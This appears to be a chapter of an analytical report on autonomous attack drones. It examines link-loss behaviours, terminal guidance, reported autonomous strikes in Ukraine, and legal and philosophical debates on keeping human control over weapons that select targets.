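| Return | No attack | The drone abandons the attack |
| Circle and retry | No attack unless the link recovers | The attack waits for the link |
| Crash or disarm | No attack, and the army loses the drone | The drone abandons the attack, and the army loses it |
| Continue to the chosen target | There is no target yet, so another behaviour has to apply | The attack goes ahead |
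| Search for a new target | The drone may attack something nobody chose | The drone may attack the chosen target or a different one |

A drone that returns home when its link breaks leaves the engagement decision entirely with people. But an enemy who jams the link often jams satellite navigation too, so the drone may arrive in the wrong place with a live warhead. Many FPV drones also lack the battery for a return trip.

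If the drone circles, the supervisor can still decide whether to attack once the link returns, and climbing may restore the link by regaining radio line of sight. The danger is that the drone acts on an outdated approval. A supervisor who approved an attack on a lorry four minutes ago has not seen who has walked up to it since, so the drone should request approval again before it dives. This lengthens her queue just as drones are reconnecting. If 25 reconnect together and each request takes her 20 seconds, the last one waits more than eight minutes for an answer.

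The simplest FPV drones crash when the link breaks because nothing on board can fly them. A designer can make this safer by having the drone disarm its warhead first. The falling drone may still hurt somebody, the warhead may fail to disarm, and the enemy may recover the drone and read its software. Much of what investigators know about the autonomous drones described below comes from recovered drones.

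If the drone continues to a target that a person has already chosen, she made that choice from the last picture she received and can no longer change her mind. If the drone searches for a new target, she has decided only what kind of target to attack and perhaps where. The American directive forbids semi-autonomous weapons from searching for a new target in this way. The makers of the GOGOL-M, whose FPV drones search without a pilot, present it as the purpose of the design.

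### How terminal guidance follows a target

Terminal guidance software lets a drone continue to a chosen target after the link breaks. The pilot flies by hand until she sees a target, then marks it on her screen. The software stores an image of that part of the picture. In each new frame, it searches near the target's previous position for the closest match and steers the drone towards that match until impact. Once the pilot has marked the target, the drone needs no further input from her, though she can watch for as long as the video lasts.

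The target's appearance changes during the dive. A lorry that is a few pixels wide at first fills the screen by the end, and it may turn and show another side. The software therefore has to keep updating its stored image of the target, and each update can include a little of the background, until the software is following the wall behind the lorry. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This kind of gradual error might explain the miss, but the footage alone cannot show the cause.

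A simple tracker follows a lorry, a cow or a shadow equally well because it cannot recognise objects. This makes it less useful, but it also means that if it loses the lorry the pilot chose, it cannot select another target. More advanced software recognises types of object, so it can find a lorry again after trees have hidden it. That raises the chance of a hit, but if two lorries drive into a wood and one comes out, the drone may attack it even if it is not the one the pilot chose.

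Even a perfect tracker cannot check whether the attack should still go ahead. According to CSIS, the distance at which Ukrainian software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions. The longer range is a real military improvement, but it also lengthens the time a drone may fly with nobody watching. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers 300 metres in 10 seconds and two kilometres in 67 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about 90 metres. If the link fails just after a lock-on from two kilometres, somebody who was well clear of the target in the pilot's last picture may be standing beside it when the drone arrives.

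### Why jamming spread terminal guidance

Both armies have worked on this technology since at least mid-2023. The Institute for the Study of War attributes Ukraine's interest to Russian jamming and to the number of drones that lost their pilots' signal before reaching a target. When a pilot has to steer until impact, a jammer on the target vehicle only needs to break the link for the last few seconds. If she can lock on at 500 metres and the jammer is effective only within 300, she has finished steering before the drone comes within the jammer's range.

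Terminal guidance is much less useful against jamming farther from the target. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained in the summer of 2024 that Russian units were jamming along the front line instead, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. A pilot who loses the picture that early cannot mark a target. Both armies responded by making more fibre-optic drones, whose control link cannot be jammed. The alternative is to let the software find the target itself. Jamming led armies to automate the last seconds of an attack, and if the enemy moves its jammers forward, it also encourages them to automate the choice of target.

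### How many drones use it, and how often they hit

The most cited hit rates come from CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers. It reports that automatic navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, and that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since one hit takes about eight drones on average at a 12 per cent success rate and one and a third at 75 per cent.

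These figures probably overstate how well the technology works. Some of the interviewees make it, and a strike may count as a success if it lands within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular part of the target. It is also unclear whether the higher rate includes drones lost before they got close enough to lock on. CSIS summarises the gain as a three- to fourfold increase, which fits only the cautious end of its ranges (a rise from 20 to 70 per cent).

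A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years was much less enthusiastic in May 2025. The Institute for the Study of War quotes him as calling the technology "raw" and saying it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front. These drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, half the average combat distance that CSIS gives. He said the technology normally worked on fixed-wing drones with longer ranges, so the type of drone may partly explain why the two accounts differ.

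These drones were still a small part of the total. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist writing in 2026, says that reliable numbers are still unavailable but that drones with such features seem to make up a small percentage of the millions used. Nobody seems to have published a hit rate for 2026 comparable to CSIS's.

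She also gives an example of terminal guidance working as intended. In November 2025, a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link on the way to a Russian tank, and the software completed the attack. A person had chosen the tank, and civilians are seldom near tanks.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that reportedly chooses its own targets. Most of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian military and specialists who examine wreckage. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* cites a finding by Ukraine's Defence Intelligence that an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, let the drone fly and select targets by itself. The drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, so jamming satellite navigation does not stop it.

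In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported a group of six Russian drones with wings of different colours, which let them recognise one another by sight. The drones' camera navigation and Jetson computer match the V2U, although the Institute for the Study of War does not name the model. According to reports the Institute cites, Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six, and the drones could detect, classify and select targets without an operator approving the strike.

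McAuliffe adds that examples from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communications. If so, nobody could have recalled them. They may have chosen their own targets, or they may have flown to coordinates that someone entered before launch, as ordinary Shaheds do. The onboard computer makes target selection more plausible, but it is also useful for navigation.

There is therefore good evidence that Russia built a drone able to work without an operator, and fairly good evidence that its software was meant to select targets. The evidence on how well the software selected them is weak. Neither McAuliffe nor the institute describes a V2U attack in which investigators could compare what the drone hit with what else it might have hit.

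Russia's definition of human control easily covers such a weapon. McAuliffe reports that Russia defines control as the ability to set a system's parameters or deactivate it, and does not require a person to verify each target. Without a radio, people can set the drone's parameters only before launch and cannot deactivate it in flight.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone came down towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, less than 20 kilometres from the front. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published the first detailed account on 24 August, which El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* follows closely. Ukrainian commanders and the specialists who examined the wreckage said operators had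 programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Its software then selected a target there, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

The evidence is strongest on the hardware. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that the newspaper's journalists saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks, both containing Jetson Orin computers, and that Nvidia confirmed a photographed module was its product. Ukrainian air-defence officers had first suspected autonomy because the drones had no antennas for remote control. As the newspaper notes, the lack of antennas would not be enough to show autonomy, since the drone might have been following a fixed route.

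Better evidence came from the software, which the Russians had not encrypted. Investigators found pictures of the terrain and code that, according to the experts, showed the system could recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks. Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* says the unencrypted chip came from the fatal attack, whereas the intact drones the journalists saw came from earlier attacks. It would be useful to know which code came from which drone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module the best evidence yet that Russia was experimenting with autonomous targeting, but according to Rzeczpospolita she said the deaths would be the first documented case of their kind only if the findings were confirmed.

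Accounts also differ on how much the drone decided. Katola's (2026) headline is *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, while McAuliffe calls the attack an example of partial autonomy. Her description is closer to the reported facts, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose a part of it. An American official might even class such a drone as semi-autonomous, arguing that the station was the target and the recognition software was just a seeker.

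That argument would have little bearing on whether the attack was acceptable. Someone sent an explosive to a petrol station in a city, where customers and passers-by were likely to be. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia had also picked fuel pumps, gas tanks and military recruitment centres as targets for these drones. A pilot watching live video might have seen Bubynets and turned away, or might have had orders to attack regardless. The software removed the chance that a pilot would turn away, but a person decided to attack a petrol station, and that decision was probably the more important cause of the deaths.

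### The claim of autonomous killings near Chasiv Yar

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (August 2026) discussed a report, published on 10 June 2026, that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their own communications near Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and reportedly killed some of them without any person approving the targets. The test supposedly took place around mid-2024.

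The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Ukraine has not confirmed it and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to, because officially the country has no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. His claim is much weaker evidence than the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. A developer may know about a secret test that nobody else will discuss, but he also has a commercial reason to make his industry's products sound advanced.

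McAuliffe mentions reports of autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, just east of Chasiv Yar, so she may mean the same test. She doubts that the drones selected their own targets, because other reports describe them as pre-programmed. The difference matters less to the soldiers than to anyone judging the technology. A drone told to attack anyone in a certain trench only has to recognise people, which is fairly easy. It does not have to tell soldiers from civilians or detect that a soldier is surrendering.

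The two accounts differ on Ukraine's rules. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of drones Ukraine has bought for that stage. McAuliffe says, more plausibly, that the defence ministry's guidelines require a person to verify the target before the final approach. Terminal guidance after a pilot's lock-on would comply with that rule, but the reported test would not.

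She also cites a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, that Ukraine had used a drone able to select targets without a pilot's signal in attacks on Crimea, though it was not in mass production. Fedorov was in a position to know, so his claim is better evidence than a developer's recollection, but it doesn't establish whether the drone used that ability in a particular strike.

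### The ALMA test in Sweden

The January 2026 test of ALMA, a low-cost loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, is much better documented, at least as a demonstration. In *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, Tom's Hardware describes a video by Scaleout, the Swedish company that supplied the software. The drone searched a test range for about 200 seconds, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

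In one reported test, a drone picked and struck its own target after people set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that a pilot stood by and the connection lasted throughout. If the pilot could have stopped the attack, this was human-on-the-loop control. The drone reportedly did not need the connection, but the link never failed, so the test does not show how safely the drone behaves without it.

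TechRadar reports that BAE's announcement of the event does not mention the strike. The main first-hand source is therefore a video from Scaleout, which has a commercial interest. The video is good evidence that a small drone can choose between objects and attack one. But it shows only one successful flight, over a snowy range with no civilian traffic, so it provides almost no evidence about how often the software would choose wrongly on a road.

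Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes similar software in a strike demonstration at Karlskoga that used another aircraft. Tom's Hardware treats this demonstration as a separate test. The software had to find missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. It scored each detection on criteria that people can set for the mission, and the drone pursued whatever scored highest. If trees or fog hid the target, the drone flew to its last known position and looked again.

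The ranking changes during the flight, so the drone can switch targets without an operator's involvement when a better one comes into view. A commander who sets the criteria has decided that launchers matter more than radar vehicles, but has not chosen a particular launcher. A ranking also always has a top entry, so if the drone sees only three tractors and its software mistakes them all for military vehicles, one will still rank first. The software therefore needs a minimum standard below which it attacks nothing, and somebody has to set it. Scaleout mentions a confidence threshold for resuming a pursuit, but the software can also assign high confidence to a wrong label.

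The company says that heavy fog challenged its software. It is to its credit that it mentions this in what is otherwise an advertisement.

### Why Harpy has an easier job

Weapons that find their own targets are older than the current software. According to TechRadar, Israel's Harpy loitering munition has been in service since the 1990s and can detect and attack radars whose positions were unknown at launch. By the definition used here, it is a weapon with the human out of the loop. Its decades in service do not show how many attacks it has made or how many went wrong.

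A radar is easier to recognise than a lorry because it transmits. A receiver can compare the signal with those of known military radars, and this works at night, through smoke and at distances where a camera would show only a few pixels. A launcher under a tarpaulin may look exactly like a timber lorry, but an air-defence radar can't work without transmitting a signal typical of its kind.

There are also far fewer civilian objects that software could confuse with a military radar than with a launcher on a road. Software might recognise 95 per cent of its targets and mistake 1 per cent of other objects for them. On a road with one launcher and 200 civilian lorries, it would mark an average of 0.95 launchers and two lorries, so about two in three marked vehicles would be civilian. In an area with one military radar and two similar civilian transmitters, only about 2 per cent of the objects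 it marked would be civilian. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the road has 100 times as many civilian objects that it could mistake for a target.

A working air-defence radar is almost always a military target, so identifying it largely settles whether it may be attacked. This is much less true of vehicles, since an army lorry may be carrying wounded soldiers and a civilian one may be carrying shells. It is least true of people, because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, although his uniform has not changed. Software that recognised soldiers perfectly would still have to detect whether they were surrendering or badly wounded.

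The radar's crew can also switch it off, which removes the signal that the munition is following. A lorry driver has no such switch.

Harpy is still not safe to use everywhere. The signal shows what is transmitting but not who is nearby, and an enemy may put a radar next to a hospital or use a decoy transmitter to draw an attack there. Harpy may also home in on a friendly radar if Harpy's crew make a mistake about what it should look for. Its long service is a reasonable argument for letting some weapons choose some kinds of target, but a poor argument for trusting a camera to choose between lorries or between people.

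### The dilemma

An enemy can stop a drone that needs a radio link by jamming the link. A drone that carries on after losing its link avoids this problem, but nobody can recall it. A commander therefore cannot have both reliable attacks and a working abort command if the enemy can break the link.

With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the drone can then hit it without the pilot's help. This compromise works well when the jammer is near the target. If the enemy jams the whole approach, the pilot can't choose a target, and the commander again has to accept failed missions or let the software select targets. With a fibre-optic cable, the commander avoids that choice even when the whole approach is jammed, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

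Jamming can also work against the defender. A jammer beside a row of houses may save the people inside if the drone needs its pilot to steer it until impact. But a drone that has already locked on will continue its attack, and the jammer cuts off the only person who could call it off. Defenders usually cannot tell which kind is coming, so they will jam both.

A designer could at least leave a receiver on board that accepts an order to break off. The receiver would not have to transmit, so the enemy would have hardly anything to detect, and such an order needs far less link capacity than video. It would work wherever the jamming was weak or intermittent. Late V2Us reportedly carry no communications hardware, which suggests that their makers thought even a receiver was not worth including. They may have wanted to save money or weight, or feared that Ukraine would learn to send the order itself.

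## Control exercised before launch

If nobody can reach a drone in flight, the people in charge have to make all their decisions before launch. They can set where, for how long and how many times it may attack, and what kinds of target, and its software then works within those limits. By the definitions used here, the human is out of the loop. Philosophers disagree about whether people still control such a weapon, and armies will have to take a side if they want to use drones where no radio link works.

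### Limits that travel with the drone

Some limits are physical. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, points out that a weapon with one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The crew can also set the drone to deactivate itself after an hour, attack only if several sensors identify the object as a tank, or spare anything with a listed marking.

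The four main limits guard against different mistakes. A boundary keeps the drone away from places where the commander knows civilians live. A time limit restricts how much the scene can change. A list of target types reduces the number of things the software might confuse with a target. A cap on attacks contains the damage when the same error repeats, which matters most for a group of drones running identical software. (A drone that blows itself up already has a cap of one.)

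Navies have set rules for automated weapons in advance for decades. The Aegis system on American warships can track and engage more than 100 targets at once, far too many for a commander to approve one by one. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence website, the commander instead chooses among prepared "doctrines", which apply one of four levels of autonomy to each kind of threat, depending partly on where the ship is.

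Drones over land need more detailed instructions. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, a summary of an essay co-written by the retired American general David Petraeus, says commanders will have to specify boundaries, time limits, target criteria and conditions for aborting. They will also have to say what the drone should do in conditions nobody anticipated. The safest general instruction is probably to attack nothing, but a commander who wants results will be tempted to give a more permissive one.

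### The 2026 proposal for risk zones

Michael Carey, whose argument that jamming has killed off approval of every attack came up earlier, offers a replacement in the same article for the Lieber Institute. He wants commanders to exercise their judgement by choosing a program for the drone and marking up a map. A program here means the target types the drone may attack, the rules it applies and the autonomy it has. The scheme works in five steps:

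1. Testers certify each type of drone, with a rating for how reliably it carries out each program.
2. The commander divides the operating area into cells and gives each a risk classification, depending on who and what is in it.
3. He sets a ceiling on autonomy in each cell for a limited time. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a suitable rating may select and attack a defined type of target by itself.
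4. The crew load the map before launch. The drone then changes program when it crosses a line or when its clock reaches a set time, without any message from the ground.
5. When a time window expires or the drone leaves its cell, it drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new permission.

The map is necessary because one program rarely suits a whole flight. A drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon's position and empty enemy territory within minutes. A program strict enough for the village would restrict the drone needlessly over the empty territory, and changing programs by radio would require the link that the enemy is jamming.

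Armies already mark maps in a similar way. They activate "kill boxes", areas in which aircraft may attack for a set period, and draw no-fire areas around places they want to protect. Carey would add a permitted level of autonomy to each area. The level would be lower near a hospital, but autonomous attacks would still be allowed there. Only drones with a higher rating could choose targets, and others would need a person's direct control.

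A drone without satellite navigation gradually loses track of its position, so Carey would bar it from operating autonomously in a cell if its likely error exceeds that cell's limit. For example, a drone that may be wrong by 300 metres can be sure of staying inside a square 5 kilometres across only if it treats every edge as 300 metres further in, which leaves 77 per cent of the area.

A harder problem is that the commander cannot withdraw permission from a drone that has lost its link. If he learns five minutes into the window that a convoy of buses has entered the cell, he can only wait for the permission to expire, which is a strong reason to keep windows short. The proposal also leaves open whether a drone ten seconds from impact breaks off when its time runs out.

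Short windows require frequent renewals, though. A belt 100 kilometres long and 25 deep contains 100 squares of 5 by 5 kilometres. If all were active and each permission lasted half an hour, an officer would have to renew 200 an hour, or one every 18 seconds. No army would activate them all at once, and several officers could share the work. But Carey rejects approval of individual attacks partly because operators end up signing whatever the machine proposes, and he also welcomes maps drafted by AI once it classifies cells better than people do. An officer with 18 seconds per square would likewise sign whatever the AI had drafted.

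### One square for thirty minutes

Suppose a commander permits autonomous attacks on armoured vehicles in one such square for 30 minutes. To make that decision responsibly he has to know several things:

- **Civilians.** He needs to know who lives in the square, which roads they use and when, and who shelters in cellars where no camera can see them. He also has to consider who might be standing near a genuine target.
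- **Friendly forces.** He needs the position of every friendly vehicle now and its planned position until the window closes. Good recognition software is little help, because friendly armour is armour too, and in Ukraine both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles. He has to keep his own side out by giving orders.
- **Recognition errors.** An average error rate from a test range is not enough. He needs the rate for the objects in this square, in the light and weather expected during the flight.

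Wood's main example, an imagined anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration, shows why the last point matters. The weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine, so he would keep it away from building sites and use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are asleep.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises 90 per cent of armoured vehicles, but also misidentifies 5 per cent of heavy civilian machines and 0.1 per cent of cars and lorries as armoured vehicles. On a working day the square contains four armoured vehicles, ten tractors and diggers, and 200 cars and lorries. If the drones inspect everything, they will mark on average 3.6 armoured vehicles and 0.7 civilian ones, or one wrong target for every five right ones. At night, with the same four armoured vehicles but only 20 cars and no tractors or diggers, they will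 mark on average 0.02 civilian vehicles, or one wrong target for every 180 right ones, provided that the software works as well in the dark.

Capping the number of attacks also reduces the expected number of civilian vehicles hit. If the drones may attack only twice during the working day and come across the marked vehicles in random order, that number falls from 0.7 to about 0.33.

All this depends on information that starts going out of date as soon as the reconnaissance drone leaves. The table assumes that the drone's last pictures show nobody in the square, and that people outside it travel in a straight line at 5 kilometres an hour on foot or 50 by car. It gives the share of the square that someone coming from outside cannot yet have reached.

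| Minutes since the last look | Out of reach on foot | Out of reach by car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 44% |
| 3 | 81% | None |
| 10 | 44% | None |
| 30 | None | None |

If the last pictures are 15 minutes old at launch and the flight to the square takes 10 minutes, they are 25 minutes old when the window opens and 55 minutes old when it closes. People could have entered or left the square in that time.

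What people could do is the worst case, and the commander also needs to know what they are likely to do. If civilian vehicles enter at random, on average once every two hours, the chance that at least one has entered t minutes after the last look is

P = 1 − e^(−t/120)

This gives a chance of 8 per cent after 10 minutes, 22 per cent after 30 and 37 per cent after 55. On a road that shelling has closed, the chance may be close to zero all day, or it may jump without warning if the shelling stops and families leave.

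Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats limits of this kind as real control that can have more effect than an operator's last-minute intervention. But it says commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change. A commander can reduce uncertainty about the surroundings by checking them again just before launch, but knowledge of the system's performance depends on tests that other people carried out, perhaps years earlier.

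### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, which Wood quotes and criticises. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

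The drone in the square responds to a few relevant reasons. It holds fire if the vehicle is outside the boundary, if the time has run out, or if the object does not look like armour. But it does not respond if the crew climb out with their hands up. Tracing may still succeed, because the commander who drew the square can understand what the drone might do there and how that would affect the people inside. If he instead signed a map drafted by software without studying it, tracing fails too.

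Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require or adapt to everything morally relevant around them. Wood thinks this standard is too demanding for a machine. He gives the example of his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F. A colleague visits whose illness makes a cold room dangerous, and the thermostat does not respond to that reason for turning up the heat. Wood thinks that he still controls the thermostat, and that the failure is his own if he forgot about his colleague.

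Wood applies the same reasoning to a man who fires blindly into the air. He says the man has meaningful control of his gun and is using it in a negligent and criminal way. This is consistent, but campaigners adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" to rule something out, and Wood's reading makes it so easy to satisfy that people have to rely on other rules for protection.

The two positions are closer in practice than they look, because the tracking condition covers only reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A weapon that attacks incoming missiles over an empty sea has few reasons to respond to, so simple software may be enough. A weapon used in a village would have to recognise a person surrendering, a casualty on a stretcher and a child behind a wall. A commander can reduce the number of reasons the drone has to track by choosing the place and time well, but can do little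 about surrender, since any vehicle with soldiers in it may contain someone who wants to give up.

### A graded standard

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, reject a single standard for all weapons. Adapting a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels of control:

| Level | Division of work | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
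| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | In the loop |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | On the loop |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | Out of the loop |

The required level of human control depends on the mission, the location and how the weapon works. Attacking people requires more control than intercepting a shell, and operating in a town requires more than operating in a desert. Weapons that loiter, swarm or use learned decision-making also require more control because they are harder to predict. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, but states could agree on exceptions. For example, level 4 might be enough for a gun that only shoots down missiles. Level 3 might be enough when planners have already picked a target and the operator only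 has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.

Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time are tight enough that people can still reliably be said to have chosen the targets. They accept a salvo of missiles aimed at one particular line of tanks, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The square would almost certainly fail this test, because vehicles that the commander has never seen could be in those 25 square kilometres during the half hour. A field 500 metres across might pass if it held a column of tanks that a reconnaissance drone had filmed a minute earlier.

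Their approach fits the evidence on drones better than a rule that treats a naval gun and a hunting munition alike. Its weakness is that it relies on states to agree on exceptions, and states that want a particular weapon will argue for an exception that covers it. The draft treaty texts under discussion also contain limits on targets, duration and area, so negotiators have at least begun to address the subject.

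### Wood's argument for weapons that nobody supervises

Wood argues that an army may permissibly use a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch, and that the army still controls it. He assumes that the people who develop and use the weapon act in good faith, try to obey the law, and are competent, which means they know what the weapon does badly. He also assumes that the weapon does not go on learning in the field, and that no machine is an agent, so whatever the weapon does is the execution of a process that people started.

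He then argues from weapons that armies already accept. If control had to continue until the moment of impact, nobody could use anti-tank mines, long-range artillery or fire-and-forget missiles, and many missile defences would be illegal. He considers this absurd, so he concludes that control depends on whether the use of force follows from human choices in a way that people can foresee and adjust. Borrowing two terms from Sean Welsh, he says that people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but need not be in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

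In Wood's view, a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and sends a weapon able to do that, has extended his own will. If the weapon hits a bulldozer, he took a risk with a weapon he controlled, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a house the enemy is firing from, knowing that civilians may be inside. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with the distance and time between release and impact, and says he is not recommending such weapons.

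Wood is more worried about software that advises people. A planner who sends out an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas an analyst who approves a list of recommended targets may stop thinking, which Wood calls "offloading" the will. The comparison holds for a careful planner, but a tired one can reload the previous day's target area as easily as a tired analyst can approve a list.

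His argument refutes the claim that control always requires a live link, but the weapons he compares drones with are more limited than a drone searching the square. According to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, automated air defences complete attacks by themselves only within narrow limits that people set in advance. An artillery shell reaches a chosen point within a minute or two, and a mine stays where somebody put it. A drone that searches for half an hour has more time to make mistakes and more objects to misidentify than either.

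### Unpredictability, change and blame

Critics object that nobody can predict what such software will do. Wood replies that a soldier cannot predict where each fragment of a grenade will go either. But grenade fragments spread round a known point over a known distance, and most of them hit nothing. A recognition error can send the whole warhead to any spot in the square, and 20 drones with the same software may all make the same error, such as mistaking a new model of harvester for a tank. Wood accepts that a very unpredictable weapon may breach the legal duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but denies that unpredictability is a lack of control. Whether or not he is right about that, a commander who cannot estimate the error rate should not launch the drone.

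The objection that circumstances can change after launch is stronger. A competent commander acting in good faith cannot know at launch that a bus will arrive 20 minutes later. Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, which is true, but that lasts only a second or so. The comparison works best when the time between the last look at the target and the strike is close to what armies already accept for artillery.

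The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a different objection in 2007, called the "responsibility gap". He argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for a death caused by a truly autonomous weapon. He reasoned that the programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, that the commander could not control or predict its choice, and that nobody can punish a machine.

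Carey designed his map partly to close the responsibility gap. Each boundary records who set it, its rating, when it was issued and when it expires, so an investigator can ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the testers earned the certificate honestly. Those questions are much more useful than asking whether the software intended to hit a bus. Investigators can use them to identify people who were careless, which probably answers Sparrow's objection for a drone as simple as the one in the square.

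They do not cover the case in which everybody was careful. At 0.02 civilian vehicles a night, a force that opens 50 such squares should expect to hit one. The officer who signed that map acted no differently from the other 49. The senior commanders who approved the programme should answer for the strike, because they knew that about one would happen, though not where. In practice, the blame may fall on the junior officer, who is easy to identify from a time-stamped signature and ends up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review mainly about drone swarms in disaster relief, expects blame to move down in this way unless the organisation assigns responsibility by role.

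### The case for keeping a link

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, takes the opposite view, arguing that there are good military as well as normative reasons to prefer a human on the loop. With a link to the drone, the commander can close a square early, move the boundary when his own troops advance, or send the drone after a more valuable target. He also gets pictures of what it attacked.

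A link also helps against deception. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that an opponent can exploit reliance on autonomy by corrupting the data behind the software or feeding its sensors misleading inputs. If the enemy puts out plywood tanks, an operator with a live picture may spot the trick after the first strike and hold back the other drones, which might otherwise all attack the decoys. Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that keeping people closely involved makes it easier for the United States to fight alongside its allies, though with some loss of speed.

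In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he would not let it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and in his view a machine can only calculate which is likely, without understanding the situation.

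Ramos's story is weak evidence for relying on human judgement, since he had every advantage and still got it wrong. It is better evidence for keeping a radio link. He learned of the mistake from a panicked call, and a drone without a receiver could not have responded to one. Ramos also limits his claim to close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is little to confuse with a target.

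The main argument against a permanent link is that the enemy will break it. CSIS calls this tether the critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the American military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. Even a working link does not guarantee supervision, since on-the-loop oversight collapses under realistic conditions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

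Limits set before launch are enough when the target is an object such as a missile or another drone, civilians are reliably absent, and only a few minutes pass between the last observation and the strike. They can also be enough for an armoured column in an evacuated area if the search area is small. A live link is worth requiring when civilians use the roads, the drone will search for a long time, or it hunts people on foot. Drones with a live link should also have preset limits, which still apply if the link fails.

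Distance from the front is a poor guide to where civilians are, even though the most heavily jammed areas near the trenches are often also the emptiest. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who describes a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side in which movement is close to suicidal, yet the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was less than 20 kilometres from the front. An officer who coloured the map by distance alone would have put part of a city in the low-risk zone. If a launcher is on a road that families still use and there is no link to the drone, the commander should let the launcher go, even though it will fire again and will sometimes kill his own soldiers.

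## What law and military policy require

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets, so the ordinary law of war governs them, along with each government's policies for its own forces. That law is much older than drones, and a commander applies it when deciding not to attack a launcher because families use the road.

### What the law of war asks of a supervisor

The main rules come from a 1977 treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States never ratified it but accepts its central principles.

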